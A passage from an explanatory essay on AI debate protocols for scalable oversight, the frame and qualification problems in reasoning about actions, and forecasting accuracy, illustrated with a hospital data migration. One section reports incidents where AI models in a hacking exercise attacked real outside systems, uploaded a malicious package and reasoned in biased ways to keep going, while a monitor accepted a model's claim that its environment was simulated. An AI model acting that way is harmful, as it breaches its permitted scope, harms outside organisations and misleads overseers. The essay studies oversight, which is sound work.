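Alice doesn't know which claim is false either. If she picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" gives the same average. If she splits the range again without knowing where the factor is, Bob spreads his doubt over more pieces, and his estimate for a typical piece is off by even less. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

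Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can prevent this without using much more computing power than Alice. For any strategy she adopts, he could give probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. But the proof shows only that such a Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has, so in practice training would have to find him some other way.

The protocol also checks that Bob's probabilities for the pieces fit his probability for the whole. If he gave each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true and treated them as independent, they would imply a 35% chance that RSA-2048 is prime, and he knows that it isn't. So he has to say how the claims depend on each other, in this case that exactly one is false. In general, he has to give a probability to every combination of answers. Ten pieces have 1,024 combinations and 99 pieces have about 6 × 10²⁹,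 so the theorem applies only when each split has a small, fixed number of pieces.

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem. The earlier version measured Bob's mistakes by conditional probabilities, the chance that a piece is true given the answers already drawn at random for the pieces before it. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each piece is true taken by itself. In the RSA-2048 example, suppose the random draw makes the first nine claims true. Bob knows that one of the ten is false, so his conditional probability for the tenth has to be 0. But the tenth claim is true nine times in ten, so Alice could pick it, say that Bob's probability was too low, and usually win without knowing where the flaw was. This strategy fails under the corrected version because Bob's marginal probability for the tenth claim is still 90%.

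### When a split is stable

The same rules can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose all ten of her claims are true, and Bob again says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but only 10 percentage points off on each claim. Alice can earn a little by pointing this out, but her advantage becomes very small over several rounds of splitting.

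Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's split to be stable, meaning that wrong verdicts on some of the pieces have little effect on the verdict on the whole. They measure stability with a number ρ (rho), which is smaller for more stable splits. If each piece has at most a chance ε of being judged wrongly, the chance of judging the whole wrongly must be at most ρ times ε, even if the errors are arranged to do as much damage as possible.

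Suppose Alice bases a claim on a majority of 99 published papers, and 66 of them are judged to support it. A majority needs at least 50, so the claim fails only if at least 17 of those 66 verdicts, about a quarter, are wrong at once. If each verdict has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most about a 20% chance of being wrong, so ρ is about 4.

If the combination rule requires all 99 pieces to hold, one error makes the overall verdict wrong. When that error is placed at random, each piece's verdict is wrong only about 1% of the time, but the overall verdict is wrong every time, so ρ is 99.

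To earn her reward, an honest Alice needs a stable split and must be able to answer every question in it. The corrected theorem then guarantees her at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a debate with *d* levels of splitting. If she answers only some share of questions correctly, Bob can hold her average reward close to that share of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whether or not her splits are stable. An honest Alice can therefore lose the debate because of instability, but instability doesn't make lying worthwhile.

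Alice can make an argument more stable by collecting several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. This fails if the pieces are not independent. For example, ten newspapers that copied the same press release provide only as much evidence as one, and nothing in the protocol would reveal the copying.

### Objecting to a split or sampling from it

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that also relies on stability. Alice splits her claim into pieces and says which are true. Bob can object that the split is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ is above an agreed limit, and if he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a piece at random and the debate continues on that piece until it reaches a leaf.

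Bob finds ρ by giving each piece a weight, so that every set of verdicts whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total for all the pieces is ρ, which mathematicians call the fractional block sensitivity. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, for a total of about 3.9.

Bob also uses the weights to decide how often to pick each piece. In the 66-paper case, he picks each of the 66 with equal chance, and if Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false piece. He only needs to know how the pieces combine, not anything about the subject.

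With *d* levels of splitting, Bob has at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance of following the falsehood to the last level, so catching Alice takes about ρᵈ debates. For three levels with 99 pieces in each split, the number of debates varies greatly with the combination rule.

| How the 99 pieces combine | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, 66 in favour | about 4 | 64 |
| Majority rule, 50 in favour | 50 | 125,000 |
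| All 99 must hold | 99 | 970,299 |

The full tree has 99³, or 970,299, leaves. When Alice has 66 papers in favour at each level, a single debate has about a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, and the chance that 191 debates all fail to catch her is less than 5%. When every piece must hold, debating gives Bob little advantage over checking every leaf.

This protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, which uses probabilities. Bob's procedure works on every question, whatever strategy Alice uses. In prover-estimator debate, he has to adapt to Alice, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

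Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the most stable way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of *d* levels. Any reliable protocol then needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgements. That count includes the judgements that Bob predicts for himself, so the bound still applies to doubly-efficient debate, even though it asks the judge only once.

Li and colleagues assume that human judgement is a black box, meaning that the debaters can ask what a judge would say about a leaf but know nothing about how the judge reaches the answer. This is probably too pessimistic, since people's judgements follow patterns, and an AI system that has learned them may have a good idea where an error is likely to be. Li and colleagues think that progress beyond their bound will require relaxing this assumption, though they do not know how to do so.

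Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) found a related limit in *How to Avoid Debate*, which replaces debate with a single AI system that proves its answer to a judge who spot-checks it. The judge can do little checking if the answer would stay the same even with a small share of wrong human judgements. They cite an earlier proof that no such method can work for every computation. If the answer depends on every judgement being right, the judge has to check them all.

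### How much do the theorems change?

Some arguments have stable splits, but the theorems don't show how many do. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* that their paper doesn't resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

Barnes commented on the post that she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions up. Irving agreed. He hoped to see more experiments with people and more datasets designed to test for obfuscated arguments, and thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

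Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked Barnes why she wasn't more encouraged. The new protocol gave debaters no incentive to lie, even when the argument was obfuscated, and he expected that to be news to most people who knew about the problem. Barnes answered that she had always worried about honest debaters losing. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but then honest debaters lose whenever the judge can't tell their arguments from obfuscated ones. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

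That seems right for the hardest cases. Barnes also pointed out that the 2025 definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors can add up, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition allows such arguments but requires more debates. An argument with two levels of five claims that must all hold takes about 25 debates, which is manageable, but the number rises steeply with longer lists and more levels.

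Barnes saw three grounds for hope. Her recipe might not work for every claim, given what real debaters know. The honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Someone might also design a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument had a flaw. They would know this for the proof of a primality test but not for a search for factors. Such a protocol would let a judge trust some long, fragile arguments.

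Experiments with AI systems have so far added little. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions with known answers, starting both from a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The systems learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training finds, and argue that scale alone does not explain it. But a billion parameters is tiny by 2026 standards, and they trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities instead of training it to win the game. Their result is weak evidence about larger models, though it does show that researchers still have to work out how to train a good Bob, even with a proof that one exists.

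Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims, where one wrong step invalidates the argument, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many noisy pieces of evidence. But that leaves out long arguments in which every step must hold and only people can judge whether it does.

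## Why can each step be described correctly and its effects still be missed?

The false step in an obfuscated argument may be impossible to find, but it is false no matter when someone checks it or what order the steps come in. Whether an action is safe, however, depends on when it happens and what has happened before it. The hospital's transfer of the latest entries was safe only after the old system had closed. Since the 1960s, logicians and AI researchers have studied what a description of actions must include before anyone can prove what they will do.

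### Rules of logic that actions break

Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that if a set of premises G entails a conclusion *p*, then G together with any other premise *q* also entails *p*. McCarthy (1980) explains in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning* that every line of the proof from G remains legitimate when premises are added, so the same proof still works. The order of the premises doesn't matter, and a proof can use the same premise as often as it needs to.

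Lists of actions have none of these properties. An extra step can ruin a plan that worked. If someone puts the plug in a bath and runs the taps for ten minutes, the bath fills, but if they also pull the plug out before turning on the taps, it stays empty. Order matters too, because a letter can't be put into an envelope that is already sealed. Repeating a step can also change the result, although listing a premise twice adds nothing to a proof. If a lamp is off and each press of its switch turns it on or off, one press turns it on and a second turns it off again.

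Logicians have built systems that drop some of these rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Substructural Logics* surveys these systems. One of them, linear logic, drops the rules for adding and reusing premises and treats premises as resources. A cook with one egg can make a small omelette or a batter, but not both. In the same way, a proof in linear logic can use up the premise "there is an egg". The order of premises still doesn't matter in linear logic, so it can express the order of a plan only indirectly, through what each action uses up and produces.

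Actions also have timing, which premises lack. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a table with a glass of water on it. If two people lift the left and right ends at the same moment, the table stays level, but if they lift one end and then the other, the glass slides off.

### What an action leaves alone

We can reason about actions in ordinary logic by making every statement name the situation it is about, so that no later action can make it false. "The lamp is on" becomes false when someone presses the switch, but "the lamp was on at nine o'clock" stays true. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) developed a language of this kind, the situation calculus. They wanted a computer program that would decide what to do by proving that a strategy would reach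 its goal.

They also described a simpler program that would only check such proofs, which they called the Missouri program after the state's motto, "Show me". An experimenter would give it the steps of a proof that it should carry out some strategy. The program would check the steps and, if they were all valid, carry out the strategy. This proposal to judge a plan by checking an argument for it came half a century before AI debate.

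McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that if one person looks up another's number in the phone book and dials it, the two will talk. Their premises included that the caller has a telephone and that the other person is at home. The conclusion didn't follow, because nothing in the premises ruled out that the caller lost the telephone while looking up the number. They had to add a premise about what looking up a number leaves unchanged.

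The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses an even simpler case. A red object is in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The model has two rules:

- After someone paints an object a colour, it has that colour.
- After someone moves an object to a place, it is in that place.

These rules imply that the object ends up in the garden, but not that it ends up blue, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. The author has to add that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. These statements are called frame axioms, and needing so many of them is the frame problem.

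With M actions and N properties, there are M × N pairs. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, and each pair where this is so needs a frame axiom, a statement that the action doesn't change the property. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, there are 100,000 pairs. If each action changes five properties, 500 pairs need a description of the change, and the other 99,500 need a frame axiom.

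The natural remedy is a single rule that nothing changes unless there is a reason to think it does. But such a rule has exceptions, and nobody can list them all in advance. For example, moving an object doesn't change its colour unless someone moves it into a pot of paint. Anyone who learns about the pot has to withdraw the conclusion that the colour stayed the same, but in monotonic logic, adding a premise never invalidates an earlier conclusion.

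### A gun that unloads itself

In the 1980s, researchers therefore turned to non-monotonic logics, which let a reasoner draw conclusions by default and withdraw them when new facts arrive. A common approach was to assume that every property persists and to prefer the account of events with the fewest exceptions. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University found a short story for which this approach fails.

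Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a turkey called Fred. Firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him. In the intended account, the gun stays loaded during the wait and Fred dies, so the only exception to persistence is that Fred stops being alive. In a rival account, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives, so the only exception is that the gun stops being loaded. Each account has an exception that the other lacks, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the first.

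Everyone knows that waiting doesn't unload a gun, but nobody had written that down, and the default rule was meant to make writing it down unnecessary.

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the account in which changes happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for Fred, who dies after the wait. It gives the wrong answer for a car stolen from a car park overnight, because it implies that the car disappeared just before its owner came back. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues conclude that the methods based on minimising change were very complex and still missed some of the conclusions people expect.

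### Listing the causes of each change

In 1991, Raymond Reiter published a solution that uses only ordinary logic. It lists everything that can change each property, instead of listing what each action leaves unchanged.

Let F be a property, *s* a situation, *a* an action that is possible in *s*, and do(*a*, *s*) the situation that results. Write γ⁺(*a*, *s*) for the conditions under which *a* makes F true, and γ⁻(*a*, *s*) for the conditions under which it makes F false. Reiter's successor-state axiom for F is:

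F(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ γ⁺(*a*, *s*) ∨ (F(*s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻(*a*, *s*))

F is true after the action exactly when the action made it true or F was already true and the action did not make it false.

Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, give a rule under which an object is broken after an action exactly when a robot dropped it and it was fragile, or a bomb exploded next to it, or it was already broken and the action was not a repair. Because the rule covers every case, nobody has to add separately that opening a door leaves a vase intact.

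The same method works for the turkey example. The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action loaded it, or it was already loaded and the action neither fired nor unloaded it. Waiting does neither, so the gun is still loaded at the time of the shot.

A model with 1,000 properties needs about 1,000 of these axioms instead of almost 100,000 frame axioms. Some may be long, because each axiom has to cover every action that affects its property. *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020) points out that thousands or even millions of actions may affect the same property.

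The saving depends on what Bacchus and colleagues call a completeness assumption, which is that the author has listed every way the property can change. An author who writes "exactly when" still implicitly asserts all 99,500 statements of non-effect. If the list leaves out a cause, the axiom is false, but it has the same form as a true one.

### The spoon in the cup

Some effects are easy to leave out because they are indirect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard and then has to update its record of the room. The cup is in a new place, but the teapot hasn't moved and the temperature is the same. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too, although the robot did nothing to it directly.

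The ramification problem is how to account for such indirect effects without listing them separately for every action. To list them, an author would have to mention the spoon in the descriptions of lifting the cup, tilting it, dropping it and so on, and then do the same for everything else a cup might hold.

One remedy is to state general laws, such as that anything in a cup is wherever the cup is. The robot first works out the direct effects of an action, then applies the laws to find the rest. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues illustrate this with a light that has two switches and is on only when both are up or both are down. If switch *a* is up and switch *b* is down, the light is off, and flipping *a* turns it on. If both are up, flipping *a* turns the light off. "Flip switch *a*" describes the step completely and correctly in both cases, but the effect on the light depends on the position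 of switch *b*, which isn't part of that description.

Reiter's original solution does not cover laws like these. As Bacchus and colleagues explain, a law can imply causes that are missing from a property's list, which breaks the assumption that the list is complete. Researchers later extended the method to some kinds of law by working out the laws' consequences in advance and adding them to the axioms.

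A law helps only if somebody has written it and the robot has the facts it applies to. Many AI programs use what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which they update whatever the action directly concerns and leave everything else as it was. This saves a lot of computation, but a robot whose task has nothing to do with spoons will keep recording the spoon as in the cupboard.

### The rowboat

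A step may also fail to have its intended effect because something it needs is missing. McCarthy called this the qualification problem and used the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks have to be present and unbroken, and they have to fit each other. Somebody can always think of another condition to add to the list.

McCarthy and Hayes had already met this difficulty in their telephone call example. The page with the number might be missing from the phone book, someone might have inked the number out, the phone system might be down, or the person being called might suddenly fall ill. They suggested letting the program conclude that dialling "normally" leads to a conversation, unless it had a fact to the contrary. They warned that the idea was very tentative and might prove useless.

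McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, returned to the problem through a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines someone who suggests walking upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle doesn't mention or rule out. On hearing the proper solution, this person objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

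McCarthy's answer was a formal rule for assuming that the boat works unless the known facts give some reason to think it doesn't. People who set puzzles rely on this assumption as a convention, which McCarthy called a "rule of inference". Someone who met the six travellers on a real river bank should treat it as a guess, or what he called a "rule of conjecture". Giving each obstacle a probability would not avoid the problem, because people have to think of the sea monster before they can decide how unlikely it is.

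A plan under review can look a lot like a puzzle. It comes as a few written sentences, and the reviewer naturally assumes the author has mentioned everything that matters.

### Proving that a plan works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved, because AI researchers can now use a manageable number of axioms to state what actions change and what they leave unchanged. With a complete model of this kind, researchers can prove that a plan will succeed.

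The usual method is regression, or working backwards from the goal. Suppose the goal is for a switch to be up after someone flips it twice. It is up after the second flip if and only if it was down before that flip, and it was down then if and only if it was up at the start. So the plan works if the switch starts up, which anyone can check by looking.

We can treat the hospital's plan the same way. Suppose the model includes the facts that only ward staff make entries in the old system, that they can't do so once step 2 has closed it, that step 3 copies everything the old system holds at that moment, and that nothing removes entries from the new system. An entry made in the old system survives if it is in the new system when staff erase the old disks in step 5. Step 4 removes nothing, so the entry only needs to be there after step 3. Step 3 copies every entry made before the transfer. Staff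 made all the old system's entries before then, because step 2 had already closed it, so no entry is lost.

In the swapped plan, the proof fails at the last point because staff can still make entries between the transfer and the closing. Checking the proof therefore distinguishes the two orders, which no combination rule could do using verdicts on the five steps alone. The proof is also an ordinary argument, so a debater could attack one of its premises and a program like Lean could check its inferences.

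Suppose the hospital's laboratory has a machine that analyses blood samples and writes the results straight into the old system's database, using its own account. Step 2 locks the staff accounts, but the machine keeps writing. Staff finish the transfer at half past midnight and erase the old disks at six in the morning. Between those times the machine writes 45 results, which are all lost when the disks are erased.

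The staff carried out step 2, "close the old system to new entries", as the people who wrote and approved the plan understood it. They locked every account that anyone had thought of as a way to make entries. This didn't close the old system to every new entry, and none of the five steps mentions the machine.

The proof is still valid, and Lean would still accept it, but its premise that only ward staff make entries is false of this hospital. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues take a similar view of the qualification problem. They trace it to the modelling that comes before any proof, since every model leaves out some of the world it describes.

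A mathematician proving something about the integers doesn't face this risk in the same form, because no overlooked equipment can affect the result. But a reviewer who approved the migration has to withdraw that approval once somebody mentions the laboratory machine, even though every inference behind the approval was sound.

### When to stop looking

McCarthy noted that a program that plans by assuming it has all the relevant facts could act on the plan at once or first look for more facts that might change it. He didn't say how long it should look. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this question "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking" and doubted that any set of rules could solve it.

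Fodor objected to the idea of considering only what is relevant, because nobody can draw the limits of relevance in advance. Scientists sometimes find that a fact from a distant field bears on a theory, and in the same way anything might turn out to bear on the consequences of an action. What is relevant also depends on the purpose. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if the robot is cleaning, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now clear.

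The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules about context lead to a regress. A program has to identify its context before it can determine which facts are relevant. But to identify the context, it has to pick out the relevant features, which requires a wider context, and so on.

Fodor questioned whether most things stay the same when someone acts. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so switching off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. Nobody would put "is a fridgeon" in a model, but the example shows that whether most things stay the same depends on which properties someone chose to list.

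Other researchers reply that human reasoning has limits too. A chess novice misses consequences even though every piece is visible. A theory of rationality can allow for limited time and computing power, and someone who stops looking at a sensible point has not reasoned badly just because they missed something. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain when it is sensible to stop.

The reply is a good defence of the reviewer, who can't fairly be blamed for failing to consider everything, but it is less help to the patients whose results disappeared. The hospital's position is also less hopeless than Fodor's argument makes it look. The reviewer only needs to survey whatever can write to the old system. All such writing goes through one database, so the hospital could list every account that had written to it in the past month, and the list would include the laboratory machine. To think of this,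 the reviewer has to start from the property that matters, as Reiter did, rather than from the five steps. Fodor's worry is much more serious for a government planning a new tax, because the consequences don't all pass through a single database.

Dreyfus's and Fodor's arguments were mainly about programs that store knowledge as sentences and reason by explicit rules. Today's language models work differently and have little trouble inferring that a spoon moves with its cup, but they can still be badly wrong about the situation they are acting in.

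### Acting in the wrong situation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which this happened. The company was testing its Claude models with exercises that required a model to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve secret information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access, and in all four cases they broke into real systems belonging to outside organisations.

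The models had different beliefs about whether their targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model decided it was using a complete replica of the internet, but eventually realised its mistake and stopped its attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

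When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July 2026, it treated them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. The models had seen considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and Anthropic concluded that they had interpreted it in ways that favoured carrying on, which it called biased reasoning. It also found the models reckless, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

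The false instruction therefore explains only part of what went wrong, because an AI system with better judgement would have taken the evidence seriously and stopped. Even so, the incidents show that a step's effects can depend on something outside its description. The same commands to upload a malicious package can be a harmless part of an exercise if the repository is simulated, or an attack on strangers if it is real. Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

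## What does a reviewer judge when judging a single step?

Suppose the hospital finds out about the laboratory machine and adds a step to disconnect it. A reviewer still has to judge whether each step will work. One step relies on the transfer finishing before the morning shift. Nobody can know whether it will until that morning, so the reviewer can only estimate how likely it is. In a proof, the matching claim would be that line 16 follows from lines 12 and 15, which a reader can check right away.

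Even that likelihood depends on the steps before it. Suppose the transfer has a 95% chance of finishing in time if the old system closes at midnight, but only 60% if it closes at two o'clock. If the old system has an 80% chance of closing on time, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 88%. A reviewer who sees this step alone could reasonably answer 95%, 60% or 88%. Line 16, by contrast, follows from lines 12 and 15 whether or not those lines are true.

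Most leaves of a plan are forecasts, but a reviewer can settle a leaf now if somebody could find the answer before the plan starts and nothing that happens later could change it. The hospital can count the entries in the eight o'clock copy, or run the transfer program on a few hundred old records to see whether allergy notes come through intact. But the plan depends on the network's speed on Saturday night, so a measurement on Tuesday afternoon is good evidence for a forecast but doesn't settle the leaf. A reviewer can usually tell whether a leaf is a forecast by asking what date the claim is about.

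Irving and colleagues remark that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. A reviewer reading a plan has a similar problem, because most of the outcomes the plan depends on haven't happened yet.

### Scoring a forecast

An 80% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen, so researchers judge forecasters by comparing many of their probabilities with what happened, usually using the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, defines this score as (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

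The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect their best (lowest) score when they state what they believe. If a reviewer believes the transfer has an 80% chance of finishing in time and says 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If she says 100% to please her manager, it is 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. Saying 60% to be cautious also gives 0.20. In general, if she believes *p* and says *q*, she expects *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* = *p*.

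Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the hospital scored her by the plain distance between *q* and *o*, she would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 80% and 0.20 for saying 100%, so reviewers would learn to round every likely step up to 100%.

Even with a proper scoring rule, it takes many outcomes to tell which reviewer forecasts better. Suppose a transfer has an 80% chance of arriving on time, and one reviewer says 80% while another says 60%. One time in five the transfer is late, and the reviewer who said 60% gets the better score. After fifty such forecasts, the reviewer who said 80% is ahead about 94% of the time.

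Very safe steps are even harder to judge. A step with a 95% chance of working gets through its first thirteen uses without a failure about half the time, and a reviewer who called it 99% safe would then seem to be right. This error is hard to notice in a single step, but it can decide whether the plan is a good idea. A plan that needs twenty such independent steps to work succeeds 82% of the time at 99% per step and only 36% at 95%.

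Forecasters can also fail in more than one way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Murphy's 1973 division of the Brier score into parts. One part, reliability, reflects whether things given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Another, resolution, reflects whether the forecaster gives different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. A reviewer who says 88% about every transfer could be perfectly reliable yet no help in choosing between two plans.

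### Choosing the luck

Debaters might try to deal with chance by simulating the plan, with Alice describing how it will unfold and Bob challenging her account. The halving method can't settle their dispute once chance is involved. Worse, as Irving and colleagues noticed, Alice can choose the chance events herself, so she can make every step plausible and still arrive at an outcome that would almost never happen.

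Suppose the hospital brings the new system to twenty wards, one after another, and each ward has a one-in-ten chance of getting through its first day without calling for technical help. The plan has no budget for a help desk. Alice describes a rollout in which none of the wards calls. A judge who looks at any one ward sees something that happens one time in ten, and has no reason to call it false. But if the wards are independent, the whole story has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. In a typical rollout, about eighteen of the twenty wards would call for help.

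Bob can't win just by pointing out that the story is improbable, because every detailed story is improbable. Any exact sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, however ordinary it looks. He needs a measure that shows the chance events consistently leaning in one direction, and here he could count the wards that didn't call. Irving and colleagues think this will sometimes work, but they don't believe such a measure always exists. It would be much harder to find if Alice relied on luck in different kinds of events, such as a quiet night in one ward and an unusually fast network in another.

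They considered other solutions. Fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, makes the simulation deterministic again. But the debaters would then have to learn exactly what follows from those particular numbers, which is probably hopeless if small changes grow quickly. Bob could instead tell a rival story, just as plausible step by step, in which the plan fails. That shows that one story can't settle whether the plan works. But a dishonest Bob could do the same against an honest Alice whose story was typical. In 2018 they left the problem open.

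### Flipping the coins together

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice states a probability at each step, given everything that has happened so far in the simulation. She and Bob then draw the result together, so neither side chooses how chance events turn out.

Alice and Bob each choose a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's, then add the two and drop any whole part. If Alice's number is 0.62 and Bob's is 0.71, the sum is 1.33 and the result is 0.33. If Alice has said that the transfer has a 90% chance of finishing in time, any result up to 0.90 counts as finishing in time, so in this run it does. As long as one of them picks at random, the result is random too, whatever the other does. To keep the numbers hidden, the protocol gets each one from a separate copy of the debater that can't communicate with the rest.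 A trusted outside source of random numbers would also work, and the team's Lean version of the theorem uses one.

Alice can no longer count on twenty wards in a row staying quiet unless she claims that each was likely to. Bob checks these claims and can stop the debate at any step where he thinks her probability is wrong. The judge then looks only at that step. The method also works when steps depend on each other, because each probability takes the earlier results as given. For example, if the draw has the old system closing at two o'clock, Alice has to give the chance of finishing given that closing time.

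The judge settles a disputed probability by sampling the step many times and comparing the observed frequency with Alice's number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the review of caffeine studies. Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them find one.

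This works for caffeine because there are plenty of raters, and the judge can put the same question to each of them. The hospital can't repeat the same Saturday night several hundred times, which is roughly what it would take to estimate a 95% chance to within two percentage points. The protocol allows for random responses from the world as well as from people, but it assumes that the judge can keep drawing new ones under the same conditions. For a step that will happen only once, the dispute shifts from Alice's choice of luck to her choice of probability, and the protocol can't settle it.

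The theorem also assumes that small errors in the steps' probabilities cause only a small error in the final answer's probability. If no step's probability is off by more than δ, the final answer's must be off by less than *K* × δ, for some modest number *K*. The number of samples the judge needs grows with *K*². In the twenty-step plan above, each probability was 4 points too high and the chance of success came out 46 points too high, more than eleven times as much. Plans in which everything has to work therefore take many samples to check this way, for much the same reason that arguments with that structure are unstable. The constants are also large. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge draw around 20 million samples, though a practical version could use fewer if less certainty were acceptable.

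Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that arguably one of the most important cases for oversight is a system that proposes a plan and then argues at length that the plan will have the desired result. But without repeated sampling, somebody has to be good at stating the probabilities.

### Does splitting an estimate improve it?

Checking a plan in parts assumes that people estimate small things better than large ones. In a typical experiment, some people directly estimate an unfamiliar quantity, such as the number of nappies a country uses in a year, while others estimate the number of babies and the nappies per baby and multiply. In a 2001 review of the evidence, the decision researcher Donald MacGregor concluded that splitting an estimate this way helps most when the quantity is very uncertain. In earlier experiments with ten estimation problems, he and J. Scott Armstrong had found that splitting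 often made estimates of other quantities less accurate.

MacGregor also warned that multiplying is sensitive to errors in the same direction. If ten factors are each 10% too high, their product is about 2.6 times the true value. If some are too high and others too low, much of the error cancels.

With plans, there is good reason to expect errors in the same direction, because people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. Their estimates for the case where everything went as badly as possible averaged 49 days.

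If a planner is too optimistic about every step by a similar amount, the total will be too optimistic as well. A reviewer can do better by asking how long other hospitals' migrations took, but then the reviewer is judging the whole plan rather than its individual steps.

### How good are AI forecasters?

AI systems have recently begun to forecast public events about as well as the best people do. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model it had tested, GPT-4.5, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding forecasting records. The institute expected the gap to close in about a year.

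The gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed a little sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters' (*p* = 0.41 for Cassi's system, which ranked first). Cassi's system breaks each question into subquestions before it searches for news. Its result is consistent with the hope that splitting helps, but the institute doesn't separate the effect of that stage from the rest.

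There are fair objections to the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts are a single snapshot from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a weakness. Dominus (2026) raises a different problem, with the questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction markets. Forecasters receive the market price along with each of these questions, and after a correction for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters on the board had beaten that price. A system that copied the price would have looked very good. This problem doesn't affect the benchmark's other questions, which are generated from economic and other data series. On those, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary board.

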